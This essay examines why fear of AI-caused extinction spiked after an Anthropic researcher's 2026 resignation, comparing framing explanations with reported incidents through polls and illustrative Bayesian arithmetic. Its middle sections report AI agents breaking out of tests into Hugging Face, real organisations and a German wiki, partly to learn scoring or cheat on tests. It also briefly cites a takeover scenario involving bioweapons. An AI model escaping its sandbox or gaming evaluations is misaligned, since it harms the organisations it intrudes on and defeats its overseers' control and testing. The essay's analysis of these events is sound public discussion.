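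Coxon's claims were narrower than many headlines suggested. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but he didn't call it fake.

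His posts had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

### Two explanations

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published on October 7, the science writer Philip Ball points out that the claims were old. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the case in a 2014 book, and Stephen Hawking had repeated such warnings for years. Ball attributes the reaction to the AI industry. He thinks it has set the terms of the debate by exploiting old stories about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Journalists then assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Ball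 suspects that the companies now believe the myth themselves.

In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Nathan Hamiel (2026) adds three causes: films about murderous robots make such robots seem more likely to viewers, worried people hear mostly from each other, and AI companies like talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Abrams (2026) had already complained on July 6, in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, that executives' apocalyptic language was worrying the public, though she allowed that the warnings might be credible.

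The rival explanation is that people had new evidence. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported on August 26 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April.

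According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), Reuters also reported, the weekend before Coxon resigned, that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year and used it to help them cheat in tests.

These incidents are evidence for the weak version of the second premise, that training sometimes produces behaviour developers didn't want. They are much weaker evidence for the fourth, since people stopped the agents and fixed what they could. Coxon himself called such events "warning shots".

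### Whose estimate, and is it too high?

Hubinger's figure is for human extinction by about 2036. It is his own estimate, not Anthropic's, as EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning* points out. In the early summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 5 percent chance of a lesser catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, by 2100. Hubinger therefore thinks a much worse outcome is at least twice as likely in about a seventh of the time. But the median estimate among AI safety leaders at the February 2026 summit was 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment this century, so his estimate would have surprised few people there.

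Ball writes that the real counter-argument is about the framing rather than the numbers. Framing might explain why a television audience believed Hubinger, but it can't show that 10 percent is too high.

Hamiel does argue that the claim is wrong, because it relies on speculative technology and because people who predict extinction never explain how it would happen. The first objection is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure about the next ten years, though any forecast about future machines is about something that doesn't exist yet. The second is wrong about at least one group, since *AI 2027* describes an AI that secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons and then triggers them with a chemical spray. A detailed story can still be very unlikely. Hamiel also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which couldn't show in any of its scenarios that AI would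 definitely threaten extinction, but couldn't rule it out either. That is some reason for a lower estimate than Hubinger's, but it doesn't show how much lower.

The critics' explanations also fit the audience better than they fit Hubinger. He used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, so he was probably worried long before the break-ins or the coverage. Selection or deference would more plausibly explain his estimate. The public's reaction is easier to test, because the critics' two explanations both predict who should have reacted and when.

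### What each explanation predicts

| | If framing and stories caused the alarm | If the break-ins caused it |
|---|---|---|
| When concern rises | After Coxon's posts in September | From late July, when the companies disclosed the break-ins |
| Who becomes concerned | People who saw the warnings, even if they knew nothing of the break-ins | People who knew of the break-ins, even if they had never heard of Coxon |
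| When coverage moves on | Concern falls back | Most of the concern remains |
| Skilled forecasters | Their estimates barely change | Their estimates rise, possibly before September |

Both causes could have worked together. A reader who dismissed the Hugging Face story in July might have remembered it when she read Coxon's posts, and only then become worried.

### When concern rose

The largest reaction came in September, which favours Ball's view. In July, an open letter urged the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. More than 1,100 people who work at leading AI companies signed it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. They signed it after the OpenAI break-out and had far more standing than Coxon. Yet Lichtenberg says the political response to Coxon was faster and more bipartisan than the response to the letter or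 to any of the earlier resignations he considers.

But Mrinank Sharma had also resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post got roughly 1 million views in 48 hours. The myth of the brilliant inventor and the films about robots were just as available then as in September, so they can't by themselves explain why Coxon reached about a hundred times as many people. Something else must have changed, possibly the break-ins.

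There are other possible explanations. Polls found that Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and Lichtenberg thinks this made them readier to hear bad news about AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* disagrees, and treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as separate. Or Coxon may have been lucky, because an availability cascade can start with little more than good timing. Lichtenberg notes that such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

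Views also measure attention rather than belief. To find out what people believed, we need polls that asked the same question before and after the summer. Pew Research Center (2026) provides a good baseline. Between June 22 and 28, just before the break-ins became public, 52 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The figure had been between 50 and 52 percent in every survey since the summer of 2023, up from 38 percent in December 2022. A sharp rise by August would be strong evidence that the break-ins caused the alarm. If the figure stayed at 52 percent until September 8 and then rose, Ball's explanation would be much more plausible.

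Other measures had started to rise before either proposed cause. Well before the break-ins became public, YouGov found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March 2025. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of fears for the first time, with harm to politics third and harm to the economy seventh. Chapman conducted the survey in the spring.

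Polls taken after Coxon's posts show that worry had grown. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll of September 18 to 21, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared on September 22. But both explanations predict more concern by then than in June, so telling them apart would require polls from August.

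Existing polls can't fill the gap because their wording differs too much. In October 2025, 53 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27 percent of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely in a poll that ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026. Nothing suggests that half of the people who were worried in October had changed their minds by then. A difference of 26 points between two wordings could hide almost any effect that Coxon or the break-ins had.

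### Who became concerned

The clearest change is that concern about AI ending humanity has risen among American liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent.

Neither explanation predicts this, because conservatives could also read about the break-ins and have also seen *The Terminator*. Group identity explains it better. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, while President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", so Americans could guess which opinion their side was supposed to hold. That could have raised liberals' concern above what the evidence justified, or kept conservatives' concern below it. The change also happened at some point over three years, so it is poor evidence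 about any single month.

The political gap also depends on the question. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken between September 13 and 15, in which 17 percent of voters in each party thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the same poll, 26 percent of Democrats and 17 percent of Republicans called the risk significant.

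A British poll provides some direct evidence that the warnings mattered. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* describes the September poll, in which almost one in four adults, and about a third of 18-to-34-year-olds, said that stark warnings had led them to stop using AI or use it less. But people don't always know why they changed their behaviour, and many news reports of the warnings also mentioned the break-ins. In an earlier YouGov poll, 75 percent of Britons were already concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

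People's specific fears give a little support to the other side. In an October poll of Americans reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. Coxon's most famous sentence was about extinction, but more than twice as many people worried about hacking, which the agents had actually done. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly found more worry about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself. Perhaps the public was following the evidence fairly closely, or perhaps people have always found hacking easier to believe in than extinction and would have given much the same answers in May.

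To test the "who" prediction properly, a pollster would have to ask people whether they had heard of the break-ins, whether they had heard of Coxon, and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The most useful respondents would be those who had heard of only one of the two. The pollster should also record how much respondents use AI, because Chapman found that people who use it a lot worry about it less. The presenter who reported that finding couldn't tell whether familiarity had made them trusting or optimists use AI more, and a critic of optimism would face the same problem.

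### Whether it lasted

If concern depended on coverage, it should have faded by November. In the Politico poll, 37 percent of Americans called the risk to humanity significant or thought destruction almost certain. In October, 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction. The small apparent decline could easily be due to the difference in wording between "significant" and "high", or to different companies asking the questions.

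Questions about how "concerned" people are can also be ambiguous. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* argued that YouGov's wording doesn't make clear whether people should take into account how likely they think extinction is. Someone who thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance could still be very concerned because it would be so bad. Her answer might change after a frightening week even if her estimate didn't.

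The comparison still lacks search figures. Weekly counts of searches for "AI extinction" and "Hugging Face hack" from June to November would show when people became curious about each and how long their interest lasted, but not what they concluded.

The best way to test whether a belief lasts is to ask a panel the same questions repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put its core questions about AI to about 1,300 Americans in February and March, and again to about 1,300 in June and July. A third round in November, using the same wording, would show whether concern had risen since the early summer and stayed up after news coverage died down. The centre already breaks its results down by party, age and use of AI.

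### What forecasters did

Skilled forecasters' views are the hardest to explain by films and headlines, so a rise in their estimates would be the best evidence that the break-ins explain the alarm. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its 2026 estimates in May and June, before any of the disclosures. The same panel's answers to the same questions in August and again in the autumn would decide the matter.

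Even that test could mislead. A forecaster who had expected AI agents to break into companies by 2026 should barely change her estimate when they do. If the panel's estimates stayed the same, the break-ins might have been weak evidence, or they might have been strong evidence but good forecasters had already taken them into account. Asking panel members how surprised they were would help distinguish these cases.

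The forecasts that did appear that autumn came mostly from people who were already worried. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes a November 10 update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group expects AI able to match the employees of an AI laboratory at some point in 2027. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris responded that there was "maybe" a 20 percent chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year. His figure includes wars and other collateral damage as well as death, so it isn't an estimate of extinction. Without his answer to the same question in June, we can't tell whether he changed his mind over the summer.

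Wennerberg has his own psychological explanation, that specialists secretly enjoy imagining the apocalypse. But he believes they are sincere, and he declines to judge whether they are right. Someone who enjoys the drama could still be a good forecaster, and we can find out by keeping a record of predictions like Shlegeris's.

### An illustrative update

The evidence so far can be put into numbers, using illustrative probabilities that nobody has measured. Suppose a reader considers only two possible main causes of the public alarm, framing and the break-ins, and starts by thinking them equally likely.

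| Observation | Probability if framing caused it | Probability if the break-ins caused it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest reaction came in September, not July | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| A similar warning in February got about 1 million views | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Almost a quarter of Britons say warnings made them cut back on AI | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

A ratio above 1 favours framing. Multiplying the three ratios gives 1.5, so the reader should now give framing a 60 percent chance. Neither explanation predicted the political split, so its ratio is about 1 and the table omits it.

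Another reader could reasonably choose different figures. She might argue that new evidence was still arriving when Coxon resigned, since METR reported in late August and Reuters in early September. She would then learn nothing from the September timing and give it a ratio of 1. If she also distrusts what Britons say about their own motives (a ratio of 1 again) and thinks the February comparison is twice as strong (0.25), she should give framing only a 20 percent chance. A reader who leans towards Ball and chooses 3, 0.8 and 2 should give it an 83 percent chance. Multiplying the ratios also treats the observations as independent, although the first two both depend on how large the reaction to Coxon was.

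The results range from 20 to 83 percent, so the evidence doesn't settle what caused the alarm. One good measurement would help more than any further argument about these three. Suppose superforecasters had a 50 percent chance of sharply raising their estimates if the break-ins were the main cause, and a 10 percent chance if framing was. If the Institute repeated its questions and found such a rise, the reader who put the probability of framing at 60 percent should lower it to 23 percent. If it found none, she should raise it to 73 percent.

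These probabilities all concern why people became alarmed. To assess the danger itself, she has to ask how much more likely the break-ins were if advanced AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. Suppose she previously gave catastrophe a 5 percent chance. If she thinks careless testing would eventually have produced such break-ins in either case, she might choose a ratio of 1.1, which would raise her estimate to 5.5 percent. If she thinks controllable systems would rarely have done this, she might choose 3, which would raise it to 13.6 percent. The right ratio depends on how the agents came to attack real companies and how easily developers can prevent such attacks, and it would be the same if nobody had read Coxon's posts.
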